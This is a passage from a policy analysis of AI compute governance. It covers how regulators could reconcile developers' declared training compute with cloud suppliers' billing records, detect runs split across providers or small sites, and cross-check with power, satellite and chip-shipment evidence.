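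Warnings based on use at a single provider can also miss a large customer who splits work among several. Someone who spread 5.76 million chip-hours evenly over three providers would use 1.92 million at each, too little to trigger the first warning at any of them. Banks met this problem, known as structuring, after the US required reports of transactions above $10,000. Egan and Heim note that developers prefer one large, well-connected cluster, which makes splitting a run less attractive. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) expect advances in distributed training to let many data centres work as one, which could weaken that preference.

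Providers could compare customer lists to find purchases split among them, but US antitrust law may restrict what competitors can share. Egan and Heim suggest official guidance or legal protection, along with private set intersection, a technique that lets two companies find the names on both their lists without revealing the rest. Reporting to the regulator would avoid much of this difficulty because the regulator could add up the purchases itself. Both methods would miss a customer that uses a different shell company at each provider, unless the reports also identify the shell companies' owner.

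### What became of the American proposals

In January 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to make cloud companies verify and record who opened accounts, mainly to combat cyberattacks. In January 2024, the department proposed a rule that would carry out this order and also require cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large AI models. That September, BIS proposed a separate rule requiring developers and owners of large computing clusters to report regularly to the government. That proposal was meant to implement Executive Order 14110, which Trump revoked four months later. The customer-identification proposal had not produced a binding duty by June 2026, according to CNAS.

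Export controls have since revived parts of the idea. In January 2026, a rule in the Federal Register (2026) set conditions for exporting certain chips to China. One is that the recipient must run rigorous know-your-customer checks to prevent unauthorised remote access. The rule that took effect in November goes further. Overseas data centres that serve companies in countries including China, Russia, Iran and Cuba must identify their end users, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the text of the rule, requires checks on both direct and indirect ownership.

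Two of its provisions would be worth copying in a law on training compute. Morrison Foerster explains that the computing limit applies to the combined capacity of "linked data centers", which share resources or workloads. An operator therefore can't avoid the limit by dividing a customer's chips between connected sites. The limit also covers access through an intermediary, according to National Law Review.

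The legal basis for the November rule is less secure. WilmerHale reports that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new law to regulate remote access. Opponents could use this to argue that the agency has exceeded its powers. The Act would settle the matter by authorising BIS to regulate remote access alongside exports, issue licences for it and impose penalties. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026). ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips* reported that it had not cleared the Senate by mid-November. If the Senate doesn't pass it before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

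The Act would also cover data centres inside the United States. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, explains that BIS has few tools there because selling chips to a company operating in the US is not an export. But the Act aims to keep compute from certain foreign customers. It would not by itself require an American cloud company to report how much compute an American developer had used, so a safety regulator would need a separate law.

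### What the supplier's report should contain

Much of this information already exists in contracts and billing systems. A useful report would include at least the following.

| Field | Why the regulator needs it |
|---|---|
| Ultimate owner and anyone else who controls the customer | To connect shell companies with the developer behind them |
| Affiliates, resellers and subtenants | To add up purchases by related companies |
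| Chip type, number and network connections | To find the peak speed and whether the chips could work on one run |
| Chip-hours reserved and used, by cluster and month | To calculate compute and separate idle capacity from real use |
| The customer's stated purpose | To give inspectors a claim they can test |

Egan and Heim use the US Treasury's definition of an owner, which is anyone who has substantial control of a company or owns at least 25% of it. The ownership limit alone would miss every owner of a company split equally among five partners. They also hoped that a new federal register of owners would help expose shell companies. In March 2025, however, the Treasury exempted companies formed in the US from reporting their owners, so cloud companies would have to collect that information themselves.

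Chip-hours are much more informative than a count of chips. According to Tan, the Shanghai start-up INF Tech rented about 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips through an Indonesian data centre, far fewer than it would need to train a new frontier model. But even if each chip were only as fast as an H100, 2,300 of them at 40% utilisation would pass the EU's threshold in about 127 days.

Suppliers should keep the records for at least five years, the period US export rules already use, and longer if the model is still on sale. The law should specify that these records include monthly usage logs as well as invoices.

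The law also needs a clause that overrides non-disclosure agreements. It could state that no contract may prevent, delay or penalise a report to the regulator, or require one company to warn the other before answering the regulator's questions. Without the ban on warnings, a developer would learn what the regulator had asked for and could change its own records. The agreement would still cover disclosures to anyone else, so a supplier couldn't tell a rival how many chip-hours the developer had used.

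### Whether compute is a good enough measure

Critics object that training compute is a poor measure of risk. Better algorithms let developers reach the same capabilities with less compute, and Egan and Heim acknowledge that some specialised models trained without large amounts of compute already raise concerns about biological and chemical weapons. Setting a threshold may also make compute a worse measure, because it gives developers a reason to move work into whatever the rule doesn't count. Casper and colleagues quote the economist Jón Danielsson on this point: "Any statistical relationship will break down when used for policy purposes."

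These are good arguments against using a compute figure to judge whether a model is dangerous, but they are less persuasive against using it to decide which models officials should examine more closely. Officials can use the figure before there is a model to test, and can check it against outside records. Egan and Heim want officials to review the threshold regularly, and Casper and colleagues suggest updating standards as often as every three or six months. Both proposals depend on accurate reports, because a regulator can't tell whether a threshold is too high if developers have been understating their compute.

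The objection will become stronger if capabilities depend more on what happens after the main training run. Scher and Thiergart call pre-training compute only "sometimes" a proxy for risk and think agreements may later need to focus on post-training or on running models. This is another reason to collect records of all chip-hours from suppliers. If the law later counts a different activity, the regulator can recalculate from the same records, which it could not do from a single FLOP figure.

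### What privacy rules out

Cloud customers trust providers with valuable code and data, and some providers offer "confidential computing", which is designed to stop even the provider from seeing a customer's data. Egan and Heim think a scheme that seriously reduced privacy would provoke strong opposition from industry and could drive customers to less regulated countries. They propose relying on billing records and the layout of the cluster, which the provider has without looking at a customer's code or data.

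This answers most of the objection, but the identity checks would still collect sensitive information, including directors' home addresses and dates of birth. The provider could keep the personal documents and send the regulator only names, company links and usage totals. The duty would also begin at a high threshold, so it would affect very few cloud customers.

This restraint means the provider can't confirm what the customer did with the chips. Training a large model and running one for millions of users can both take huge numbers of chip-hours, and Egan and Heim concede that a customer's stated purpose is difficult to verify. Tan notes that cloud companies generally say they don't monitor workloads but have the technical ability to do so. A regulator therefore shouldn't be too quick to accept a provider's claim that it cannot know how its chips were used. But it should need a stronger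 reason to ask for workload monitoring than to ask for billing records.

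## Matching the two sides' records

A provider's billing records show how many chip-hours a developer has to account for, though not what it did with them. If the developer's own account covers fewer, the difference is a residual, meaning paid computing time that hasn't been explained. Most residuals will have innocent causes, so an official has to subtract the time each cause explains, one at a time, and see how much is left.

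### How to compare the records

The official first needs the developer's declaration, broken down into chip-hours by cluster, month and purpose, and the provider's invoices, reservations and usage logs for the same period. The official should ideally ask both companies on the same day and show neither the other's answer, because a developer that knows it has to account for 1.7 million chip-hours can tailor its explanation to that figure.

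Loan agreements and securities filings are worth collecting too, because the companies wrote them for other readers. A provider that borrows money to buy chips may have to tell its lender who will rent them, and lying to a lender carries its own risks.

The official next has to group customers by their ultimate owner, so that a subsidiary's chip-hours count towards the developer's total. The official also has to avoid counting the same chips twice. Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* reports that Microsoft has a $44 billion deal with Nscale, a British cloud company, and Microsoft sells compute to Anthropic. A chip in an Nscale data centre could appear in Nscale's records under Microsoft and in Microsoft's records under Anthropic. Both entries would be correct, so the official would need a serial number or cluster name to tell that they describe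 the same chip.

The official can then calculate the residual:

r = S − D

S is the total chip-hours that suppliers report for the linked customers, without duplicates, and D is the chip-hours that the developer accounts for. If r is positive, the developer has left something out or a supplier has billed too much. If r is negative, the developer used chips that no supplier reported, perhaps its own. Hours on different types of chip need separate totals, because an hour on a fast chip can do several times the work of an hour on a slow one.

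The official would do better to compare the two companies' chip-hours before converting them to FLOP. Both companies worked from the same bill, so their chip-hours should agree closely, and a tolerance of 2% might be enough. FLOP figures also depend on utilisation, which is much less certain. If the official applied only the Commission's 30% margin to the final FLOP figure, a developer could leave out almost a quarter of its chip-hours and stay within the margin.

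A tolerance set only as a percentage is too generous to the biggest developers. A developer that runs 100,000 H100s for a year uses 876 million chip-hours, and 2% of that is 17.5 million, about three times what it takes to reach the EU's threshold. The tolerance therefore also needs an absolute limit. A tenth of the hours needed to reach the threshold would be about 560,000, or 0.06% of this developer's total. Billing records could plausibly be that accurate, but the developer's notes on what each hour was for probably wouldn't be, so officials would have to investigate some harmless gaps.

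### A worked example

Suppose a developer's technical documentation lists a model's training compute as 8 × 10^24 FLOP, and the developer hasn't notified the Commission. Provider A reports 6 × 10^24 FLOP for the developer, and Provider B reports 5 × 10^24 for a customer with a different name. Neither report passes the 10^25 threshold, and B has no reason to connect its customer with the developer. But ownership records show that the developer controls B's customer, and the two reports add up to 1.1 × 10^25.

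These figures assume H100s at 50% utilisation. Supplier A supplied 3.37 million chip-hours and Supplier B supplied 2.81 million, for a total of 6.18 million. The developer declared 4.49 million. The difference is 1.69 million chip-hours, or 27% of what the suppliers reported.

The official now asks all three companies for a full list of what the chips did, without mentioning the size of the gap. Their replies might sort the residual like this:

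| Cause | Chip-hours | Record that would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Error: A billed some hours twice | 40,000 | A's later credit note |
| Timing: B's report begins before work on this model did | 200,000 | Dated usage logs |
| Definition: the chips were running an older model for customers | 250,000 | Logs of customer requests |
| Unexplained | 1.2 million | None so far |

Subtracting the explained hours leaves 5.69 million, which is 1.01 × 10^25 FLOP at 50% utilisation but 9.9 × 10^24 at 49%, so the official can't yet say that the developer crossed the threshold. The finding that 1.2 million hours are missing is firmer, because it doesn't depend on utilisation. The missing hours look more suspicious if most of them belong to the customer with the different name.

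This only works if the developer has to declare chip-hours. If it had declared only the 8 × 10^24 FLOP, it could accept all 5.69 million hours and claim 40% utilisation. That would give 8.1 × 10^24 FLOP, and the gap would disappear without the developer producing any record of what the extra hours were for.

### Finding a run split between providers

*Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) proposes a way to automate part of this comparison. The aim is to detect structuring, which can take several forms. A developer might do the pieces of a training run one after another, passing the partly trained model from one provider to the next, or do them at the same time and regularly combine the results. It might also disguise the training as something else, such as a weather simulation.

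The method assumes that fewer than ten cloud companies can host the largest training runs, and that these companies know who their customers are, can record each job's hardware, duration and network traffic without looking at the customer's code, and can report large jobs to one another or to a central regulator. It also assumes that a developer wants to finish training within about 18 months, so forcing it to take three years or more would be nearly as good as stopping it.

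The first step is to pick out any job that could be training because it exceeds a limit on total operations, speed or bandwidth between machines. For a legal threshold of 10^26 operations, Seferis and Fist suggest setting the operations limit at 10^24 to catch the pieces of a split run. The second step is to add up the operations of a customer's jobs that ran in sequence, and of those that ran in parallel while exchanging a lot of data. If the total exceeds the legal threshold, or the combined speed is too high, an official inspects the customer.

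This procedure would catch the two jobs in the worked example only if someone had already linked the customers, because it examines one customer identity at a time. Seferis and Fist suggest that providers could protect privacy by reporting an identifier instead of a legal name. The regulator would have to ensure that all companies with the same ultimate owner shared one identifier across providers.

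The speed limit could also produce many false alarms. It has to be low enough that nobody could train a frontier model in less than three or four years. With a threshold of 10^26 FLOP and three years, the limit is 1.06 × 10^18 FLOP/s, the peak speed of about 1,070 H100s. With the EU's threshold it is only 107 H100s, and many companies could exceed that just by running a popular chatbot. Seferis and Fist prefer false alarms to missed training runs, and they expect the burden to be modest because few companies can afford frontier training. But the largest developers would set off the alarm every day, just as they would a warning about total use. The speed limit seems more useful for finding a large customer that the regulator hasn't heard of.

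Their assumption about the number of providers is also somewhat doubtful. Anthropic alone has large compute deals with eight companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Seferis and Fist say the exact number isn't important, which is fair as long as every provider reports. But two of the eight, Broadcom and AMD, lease or sell Anthropic the hardware itself, so in those cases there may be no cloud company keeping usage logs.

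They note that a customer could defeat the method by training the pieces almost independently and exchanging hardly any data. The experiments they cite cut communication about 500-fold, but used only four servers with eight H100s each and models of up to a billion parameters. They argue that at frontier scale even a 1,000-fold cut would leave a noticeable amount of traffic. If they are wrong, adding up all of an owner's chip-hours would still work, because the total doesn't depend on whether the jobs communicate.

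Seferis and Fist base their conclusion on a set of scenarios, arguing that the method would flag each one. They did not test it on records from working data centres, and they note that the public datasets of cloud jobs don't resemble frontier training. Their best argument is that a customer can disguise a training run only by adding activity, such as fake internet traffic, and can't reduce the number of operations the run needs.

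That holds for a customer deceiving its provider, but a provider helping the customer can report a smaller number. The method takes every measurement from the providers, so it depends on their honesty as much as on the five stated assumptions. "Likely feasible" is a reasonable verdict on structuring by a developer acting alone, but it doesn't extend to joint concealment.

### The customer missing from Nscale's prospectus

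When Nscale filed to sell shares in the United States in 2026, its prospectus did not name ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, or ByteDance's Singaporean subsidiary Spring. Spring had provided $24 million, or 73%, of Nscale's $33 million revenue in 2025. According to Tom's Hardware, a supporting document revealed the connection: a $105 million loan agreement between Nscale and Macquarie, an Australian financial group. Spring's contract gave it access to 2,304 Nvidia B200 chips at a data centre in Glomfjord, Norway.

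The Financial Times described the arrangement as legal, though it relied on gaps in US export controls. Nscale also filed the loan agreement, so it would be wrong to call this joint concealment. But an official who read only the prospectus would have missed the company's largest customer. One who found Spring in the loan agreement would still have needed ownership records to group its chip-hours with ByteDance's.

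The revenue figure also gives a rough idea of how much computing time Spring bought. At $3 per chip-hour, $24 million would cover 8 million chip-hours, or about 145 days on all 2,304 chips. That is longer than the 127 days INF Tech's similar number of chips would need to pass the EU's threshold at H100 speed. At $4 per chip-hour, the money would cover only about 109 days, so the official would need the contract price to tell whether Spring had bought enough time to pass the threshold at that speed. A B200 is faster than an H100, so Spring could have passed the threshold sooner. Spring may also have used the chips for something other than training.

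Macquarie was worried enough about Spring's parent to make Nscale monitor how Spring used the chips and report any "compute anomalies or suspicious configurations" that might breach export controls. Nscale also had an outside firm investigate ByteDance and Spring. A regulator should ask for documents like these, because a lender wants to know if its borrower is about to get into legal trouble. But Nscale does the monitoring, so if it and Spring had wanted to hide something together, Macquarie would have been relying on the same company as the regulator.

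Anthropic has since become Nscale's biggest customer, with a compute deal worth up to about $44.6 billion, according to *Nscale’s IPO filing shows $5.5bn of debt* (Dina, 2026). Anthropic gives the same figure in its own filing, so anyone can match the buyer's record of this contract with the seller's.

A contract's value is a poor measure of how much compute the supplier has delivered. Nscale expected revenue of only $307.5 million from all its customers in the first nine months of 2026, less than 1% of what the Anthropic deal could be worth. Anthropic pays Nscale only as capacity arrives and passes its checks, but a safety regulator would still need the usage logs.

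### What Anthropic's filing leaves out

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public files a registration statement, called an S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The company usually amends it several times before the sale. The first public version of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) appeared on 26 October.

It gives the $8.95 billion total for compute and infrastructure expenses in the first half of 2026, and the amendment of 2 November extended the accounts to September. According to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026), these expenses were $14.4 billion, or 329%, higher in the first nine months of 2026 than in the same period of 2025, which implies a nine-month total of about $18.8 billion.

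Neither version breaks down the spending by supplier. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026), in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, point out that Anthropic does not disclose how much it pays Amazon, Google or Microsoft, or how much of its contracted capacity is in use. As of 3 November, Anthropic had not yet filed its compute contracts with the three companies, although Strauss and O'Reilly argue that SEC rules require it to file any contract on which its business substantially depends. An official with Amazon's invoices would therefore have had no figure from Anthropic to compare them with.

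Ed Zitron's reporting made OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 public. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, notes that close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion in costs that year went to Microsoft. An official could compare that payment with Microsoft's records.

Even a payment to a named supplier would be hard to convert into chip-hours. Anthropic spent about $5 billion on short-term compute in the third quarter of 2026, at prices well above those in its long-term contracts, according to Strauss and O'Reilly. Anthropic uses four families of chips and doesn't publish how much it uses of each. It is also starting to lease equipment directly. It spreads the cost of those leases over time, so a quarter's expense may not reflect how much the chips were used.

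Money also flows the other way. Hindustan Times explains that the cloud companies sell access to Anthropic's models, keep a fee and pass on the rest. Suppose a cloud company owed Anthropic $2 billion for such sales and Anthropic owed it $3 billion for chips. If they settled the difference with a single payment, a bank statement would show $1 billion, a third of the compute bill.

Company-wide totals also make it hard for a regulator to check a single model. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion of its first-half compute bill on training, research and internal use. If that bought H100-hours at $4 each, it would provide about 2.6 × 10^27 FLOP at 50% utilisation, more than 250 times the EU's threshold. A developer this large could train an unreported model above the threshold with less than half a percent of that amount, and nobody could tell from the accounts.

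The filing's history also shows that figures reported in good faith can differ widely. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) cites a September Reuters report that put Anthropic's expected compute spending at $518 billion or more over a decade, and an October MarketWatch estimate of up to $807 billion. The November amendment put total commitments at $895.4 billion, and Anthropic estimated another $150 billion to $175 billion for deals without a fixed price, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026). These totals cover different contracts at different dates, and some include optional spending. An official who compared any of them with the suppliers' figures would find a gap of hundreds of billions of dollars even if no one had hidden anything.

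So the official should record which version of a filing each number comes from. National Law Review describes how to compare successive drafts to see what a company has added or removed. Anthropic's table of commitments stayed blank through five confidential amendments. By 17 November the company had reached its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which offered 825 million shares. When Anthropic (2026) announced the final price a day later, it was offering 980 million.

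The SEC declared the registration effective on the same day, but doing so did not verify the compute figures. According to the cover of the third amendment, the SEC has not "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus".

When one side's filing is unavailable, the other side's sometimes supplies the missing information. According to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, a SpaceX filing disclosed Anthropic's contract to pay xAI a reported $1.25 billion a month for compute while Anthropic's own filing was still confidential. Anthropic's public filing later put what seems to be the same arrangement at about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceXAI delivers all the capacity. Most likely, the deal grew or the smaller figure covers an early stage, and the dated contract would show which. The case is useful to a regulator because the buyer's confidentiality didn't bind the seller, which had its own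 investors to inform.

### When both records are false

In the worked example, the developer could eliminate the discrepancy with provider B's help. If B reported 2 × 10^24 FLOP instead of 5 × 10^24, the two suppliers' figures would add up to the declared 8 × 10^24, leaving a residual of zero. Provider A would have reported honestly and would have no way of knowing that anything was wrong.

Matching still makes concealment harder, because the developer needs at least one supplier to misreport too. It is harder still when the compute is spread across many suppliers. If eight suppliers had each provided an equal share of the 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, the developer would need the help of three to hide 3 × 10^24 FLOP, but it would need only one if a single supplier had provided most of the compute.

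An official should trust matching records less when more suppliers are willing to help developers hide compute. Suppose that 10 of 100 developers understate their compute, 2 of them with a supplier's help. Matching exposes the 8 who acted alone, and about 2% of the 92 remaining sets of records are false. If all 10 had a supplier's help, matching would expose nobody, and 10% of the agreeing records would be false. The official would then see no discrepancies and might conclude that compliance had improved.

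Records that match too closely can be a sign of collusion. A provider normally has to estimate utilisation, so its FLOP figure should differ a little from the developer's. If the two are identical to several digits, one company may have copied the other. This may be innocent, for example if the provider asked its customer for the number to fill in a form. The regulator can avoid this ambiguity by asking the provider only for chip-hours, but two careful companies could agree on a false figure for those too.

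A developer and its supplier can make their invoices, usage logs and declarations agree on a false total, so collecting more records from them won't expose it. The regulator needs at least one figure from somebody outside the deal, such as the utility that metered the data centre's electricity.

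## Estimating compute without either side's records

Even if a developer and its supplier falsify every invoice, the chips still need electricity. When Provider B in the worked example reported 2 × 10^24 FLOP instead of 5 × 10^24, it disclosed only about 1.1 million of the 2.8 million H100-hours used. An H100 draws about 1.4 kW, including its share of the power for servers and networking, so the reported hours would need about 1,600 MWh and the real ones about 3,900. If B ran nothing else at that site, the utility's meter would show about two and a half times as much electricity as the reported hours required. But a site with 100 MW of computing load can use 216,000 MWh in 90 days. The unreported electricity would be about 1% of that total, and an official would probably miss it.

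Several other kinds of evidence also come from outside the deal, and each has its own weakness.

| Evidence | What it measures | Main error | Who could falsify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Buildings and cooling equipment, which indicate power capacity | Often within a factor of 1.4, occasionally 2 | The site's owner, by changing what is visible from above |
| Electricity meters and grid connections | Energy used, and the most the site can draw | Small for the whole site, large for one customer's share | The utility, or an owner that generates its own power |
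| Chip shipments | Chips sold and where they first went | Misses resale and later moves | The seller, a distributor or the buyer |
| Chip register | Who holds each chip | Misses chips nobody registered | The chip's owner |
| Location check | The greatest possible distance from a known server | About 150 km per millisecond of delay | Anyone who copies the chip's secret key |

### The most a site could have done

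Suppose officials know only that a data centre can supply 100 MW to its computing equipment. At 1.4 kW each, that is enough for about 71,000 H100s. Running them for 90 days at 35% utilisation gives:

71,000 × (90 × 86,400) × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.35 ≈ 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP

The figure of 1.4 kW is approximate. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which explains how the research group calculates its figures for AI models, lists 10.2 kW for an Nvidia server with eight H100s, or about 1.3 kW per chip. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which covers data centres, adds 14% for other computing equipment, bringing the total to about 1.45 kW per chip.

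Cooling and lighting also use power, so a site with a 100 MW grid connection can run fewer chips than a site with 100 MW of computing load. Epoch AI assumes that a site's peak power draw is 1.2 times its computing load if one of the biggest cloud companies runs it, and 1.4 times otherwise. At those ratios, a 100 MW connection would leave 71 to 83 MW for computing.

A utilisation of 35% is realistic, but it doesn't give a maximum. The same site could reach 5.5 × 10^26 FLOP if it used 8-bit numbers, which double an H100's peak speed, and ran at 50% utilisation. A regulator who wants an upper bound should use this higher figure, and raise it further if the site might have newer chips that do more work per watt.

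This bound can show that a small site stayed below a regulatory threshold, but it can rarely do so for a large one. Under the higher assumptions, a site with less than 1.8 MW of computing load could not exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, and one with less than 18 MW could not exceed California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP. The 100 MW site could exceed the EU's threshold in under five days even at 35% utilisation.

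The bound also doesn't show how the site's chips were used. They may have spent the 90 days answering chatbot users' questions, or been idle. If 20 customers shared the site equally, each could have used about 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the EU's threshold, while a single customer with half the site could have used almost ten times the threshold. The building would look the same from above in both cases. Epoch AI acknowledges that even after a perfect analysis of a site, it sometimes doesn't know who uses it or how much of it they use.

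### How Epoch AI sizes a data centre

Epoch AI finds data centres through news reports, company announcements and satellite images. It looks for cooling equipment, because AI chips produce so much heat that most sites need large cooling units on the roof or beside the building. It estimates each unit's capacity from features such as the number and width of its fans, using a statistical model based on specifications for hundreds of cooling products. It multiplies this capacity by the number of units to estimate how much heat the site can remove, and uses the result to estimate how much power the site's computers can use.

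Epoch AI needs to know the chip type to convert a site's power into a number of chips. If the owner hasn't disclosed the type, Epoch AI infers it from what the company is thought to own, assuming three months between a chip's sale and its first use. The chip type makes a big difference to the estimate. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has 170 MW of power for computing and chips equivalent to 81,000 H100s. An official who wrongly assumed that the site used H100s would have estimated about 121,000.

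Epoch AI expects 80% of its computing power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For a site estimated at 100 MW, that range is 71 to 140 MW, or 1.4 to 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP in the calculation above. Judging by product specifications, the cooling model could be off by a factor of two in either direction. In practice, its results have been between 77% and 118% of reference values, but Epoch AI adjusted the model using those same values, so it may be less accurate at new sites.

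Misidentifying the type of equipment can cause much larger errors. When Epoch AI mistook the air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, its model gave 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building that size. Standard Amazon data centres have no obvious fans outside, so the model doesn't cover them.

Estimates based on several sources are more reliable than those based on one. For a site in Abilene, Texas, built for OpenAI, Epoch AI estimated the power capacity of each building from six sources, including company reports, cooling equipment and chip numbers. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW. Air quality permits can also help because they list backup generators, but the generators at some of the largest sites cover much less than the full load.

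Epoch AI estimates that its database covers only 45% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval of 30% to 78%. It misses many sites below 100 MW, which together could hold a lot of compute. A regulator with access to utility and permit records could probably cover more of the capacity in its own country.

Estimates of a particular model's training compute are less precise. Epoch AI uses the token formula when it can and otherwise the hardware formula, assuming 30–50% utilisation. If a developer discloses too little for either, Epoch AI can test the model on standard exams and compare its scores with those of models whose compute is known. This comparison needs no records from either company, but better training methods can make the estimate too high.

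Epoch AI's 90% ranges extend by a factor of three in either direction for its most confident estimates, a factor of ten for its middle grade, and a factor of 31 for its speculative grade. Even a confident estimate would have to exceed 3 × 10^25 FLOP for its whole range to lie above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Such estimates can justify questioning the developer, but they can rarely prove that it broke the law.

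### Secrecy agreements with local officials

Some of the best public evidence comes from local governments, which handle permits, tax deals and grid connections. Data-centre builders often ask officials to sign non-disclosure agreements. Shapero's *OpenAI rebrands data centers as ‘compute campuses,’ unveils new framework* reports that these agreements have limited public information about data-centre deals. Researchers then have to rely more on satellite images. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends these images as an independent check because permits and company publications are not reliable enough alone. However, the images are a poor substitute for a document that gives the number of generators.

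On 5 November 2026, two days after American voters backed many candidates and ballot measures that would restrict data centres, OpenAI promised to stop using these agreements. The pledge is part of its "National Community Compact", which it had been preparing for months. According to *OpenAI promises greater transparency in data centre deals after backlash* (Bass, 2026), OpenAI also promised to provide data on energy and water use and to report publicly on its progress. It wants lawmakers to restrict such agreements across the industry.

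The pledge has large exceptions. The Straits Times' *OpenAI kicks off charm offensive to change voters’ view of data centres* reports that it covers talks with public officials about future sites and that proprietary information will stay secret. OpenAI could argue that chip numbers are proprietary. Shapero quotes the company as making its commitments for "the campuses we own and operate", but partners such as Oracle own much of the infrastructure that OpenAI uses. It isn't clear that the pledge binds these partners.

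Published energy figures would still help anyone calculate an upper bound on a site's compute, especially if OpenAI reported them by site and month. A regulator should get the same figures from the utility, because a company hiding compute could also publish a false energy total. The clause that overrides non-disclosure agreements should therefore cover utilities and local officials as well as suppliers.

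### Following the chips

Chip makers know how many advanced chips they have sold and to whom. A regulator could compare those sales with the chips it has located. Epoch AI already estimates its coverage this way, with total chip sales as the denominator.

An accurate shipping record can still mislead, because it shows which company took delivery, not who controls it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells*, reported that US officials worried Chinese firms had bought Nvidia's restricted Blackwell chips through overseas subsidiaries. Chips can also move after delivery. The Business Times reported in *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) that Blackwell equipment had turned up in November 2026 at a data centre in China tied to Huang, a former executive of the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed.

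A chip register would require owners to report whenever they acquired, transferred or scrapped a chip. The owner could still lie about where a chip was, so some researchers want to verify each chip's location remotely. A server in a known place would send the chip a random number, and the chip would sign it with a secret key and send it back. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 4 milliseconds means the chip is at most 600 km away. An owner could delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, but could not make it seem closer without copying the key. The check could show which country a chip was in, but usually could not distinguish between two neighbouring data centres.

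Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, cautions that current chips lack these mechanisms and that many can't gain them through an update. Older chips would stay outside the system for as long as they were in use. If most new chips took part, though, a large group that suddenly stopped replying would be a reason to investigate.

### Training spread over many small sites

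Satellite images and power records work best when a developer trains in one large building. Rahman, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for an international halt to the most dangerous AI development, studied what would happen if a developer spread training over many small sites instead. Each site would mostly train its own copy of the model and only occasionally share updates with the others over the internet.

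Rahman built a simulator from published experiments and assumed that every site stayed within the computing power of 16 H100s. That limit comes from an international agreement that MIRI researchers proposed in 2025, under which owners would have to register anything larger. He also assumed an ordinary internet connection and up to two years of training.

In the simulation, $31 million of hardware at 34 sites matched a conventional run of 10^25 FLOP. Matching 10^26 required $3.8 billion of hardware at about 4,700 sites. These figures account for the efficiency lost by splitting training across sites. At the lower level, only 37% of the work was useful, so the chips would perform about 2.7 × 10^25 operations, which is the total that the Commission's hardware formula counts. A developer could therefore cross the EU's threshold with even less hardware than Rahman's figure suggests.

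The resulting models would also be worse. Small sites can't hold very large models, so the developer would have to train a smaller model for longer than is efficient. Rahman estimates that the $3.8 billion network would produce a model only about as good as one from a well-planned conventional run of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

Sixteen H100s draw about 22 kW, so an analyst looking for 100 MW data centres would not notice one of these sites. All 4,700 sites together would draw about 105 MW, slightly more than the single large site in the earlier calculation. They would also need as many chips as that site, so chip registers are more promising here than satellite images.

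The simulation extrapolates far beyond the available evidence. Its main efficiency estimates come from experiments with at most 16 copies of a model and 16 billion parameters, and Rahman extends them to models 10 to 300 times larger and up to 250 times as many copies. The largest published run of this kind used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about a twentieth of the EU's threshold. He considers it a robust finding that such training could cross existing thresholds, but thinks the exact figures above 10^26 FLOP are very uncertain.

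The two-year limit also assumes that an international agreement has slowed AI progress. Rahman calculates that at today's pace, a run longer than about four and a half months would be overtaken by one that started later with better chips and methods. A developer with that little time would need more than five times as many chips as one with two years. He accepts that the extra cost makes this kind of training unattractive for now. A developer with a cooperative supplier can more easily hide a run among other customers' work at a large site. Splitting the run up would make more sense if regulators began monitoring every large cluster closely.

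Rahman rates both a whistleblowing programme and a chip register with location checks as highly effective against private companies, and rates short-notice inspections medium. Against governments, he rates whistleblowing low and the register and inspections medium. He rates monitoring internet traffic very low against both, because most traffic is encrypted and this kind of training needs little of it. These ratings are his judgements, not results from the simulator.

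The chance of whistleblowing probably depends more on the size of the operation than his single rating implies. If 50 people maintained the 34 sites and each independently had a 0.5% chance of reporting it, the chance of a report would be 22%. If 470 people maintained the 4,700 sites, it would be 91%. Many of them might not know what the chips were for, which would lower both figures. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) predicts tens of thousands of sites, each with visiting technicians, and concludes that such a network would be very unlikely to stay secret. That conclusion is much less convincing for a network of 34 sites.

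Forensic accounting has a similar limit. Investigators would look for structuring and for unexplained spending on chips, buildings and staff. Rahman expects them to easily find millions to billions of dollars of such spending by private companies. They would surely notice $3.8 billion, but a large developer could easily hide $31 million in its accounts, since that is only about 0.3% of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026.

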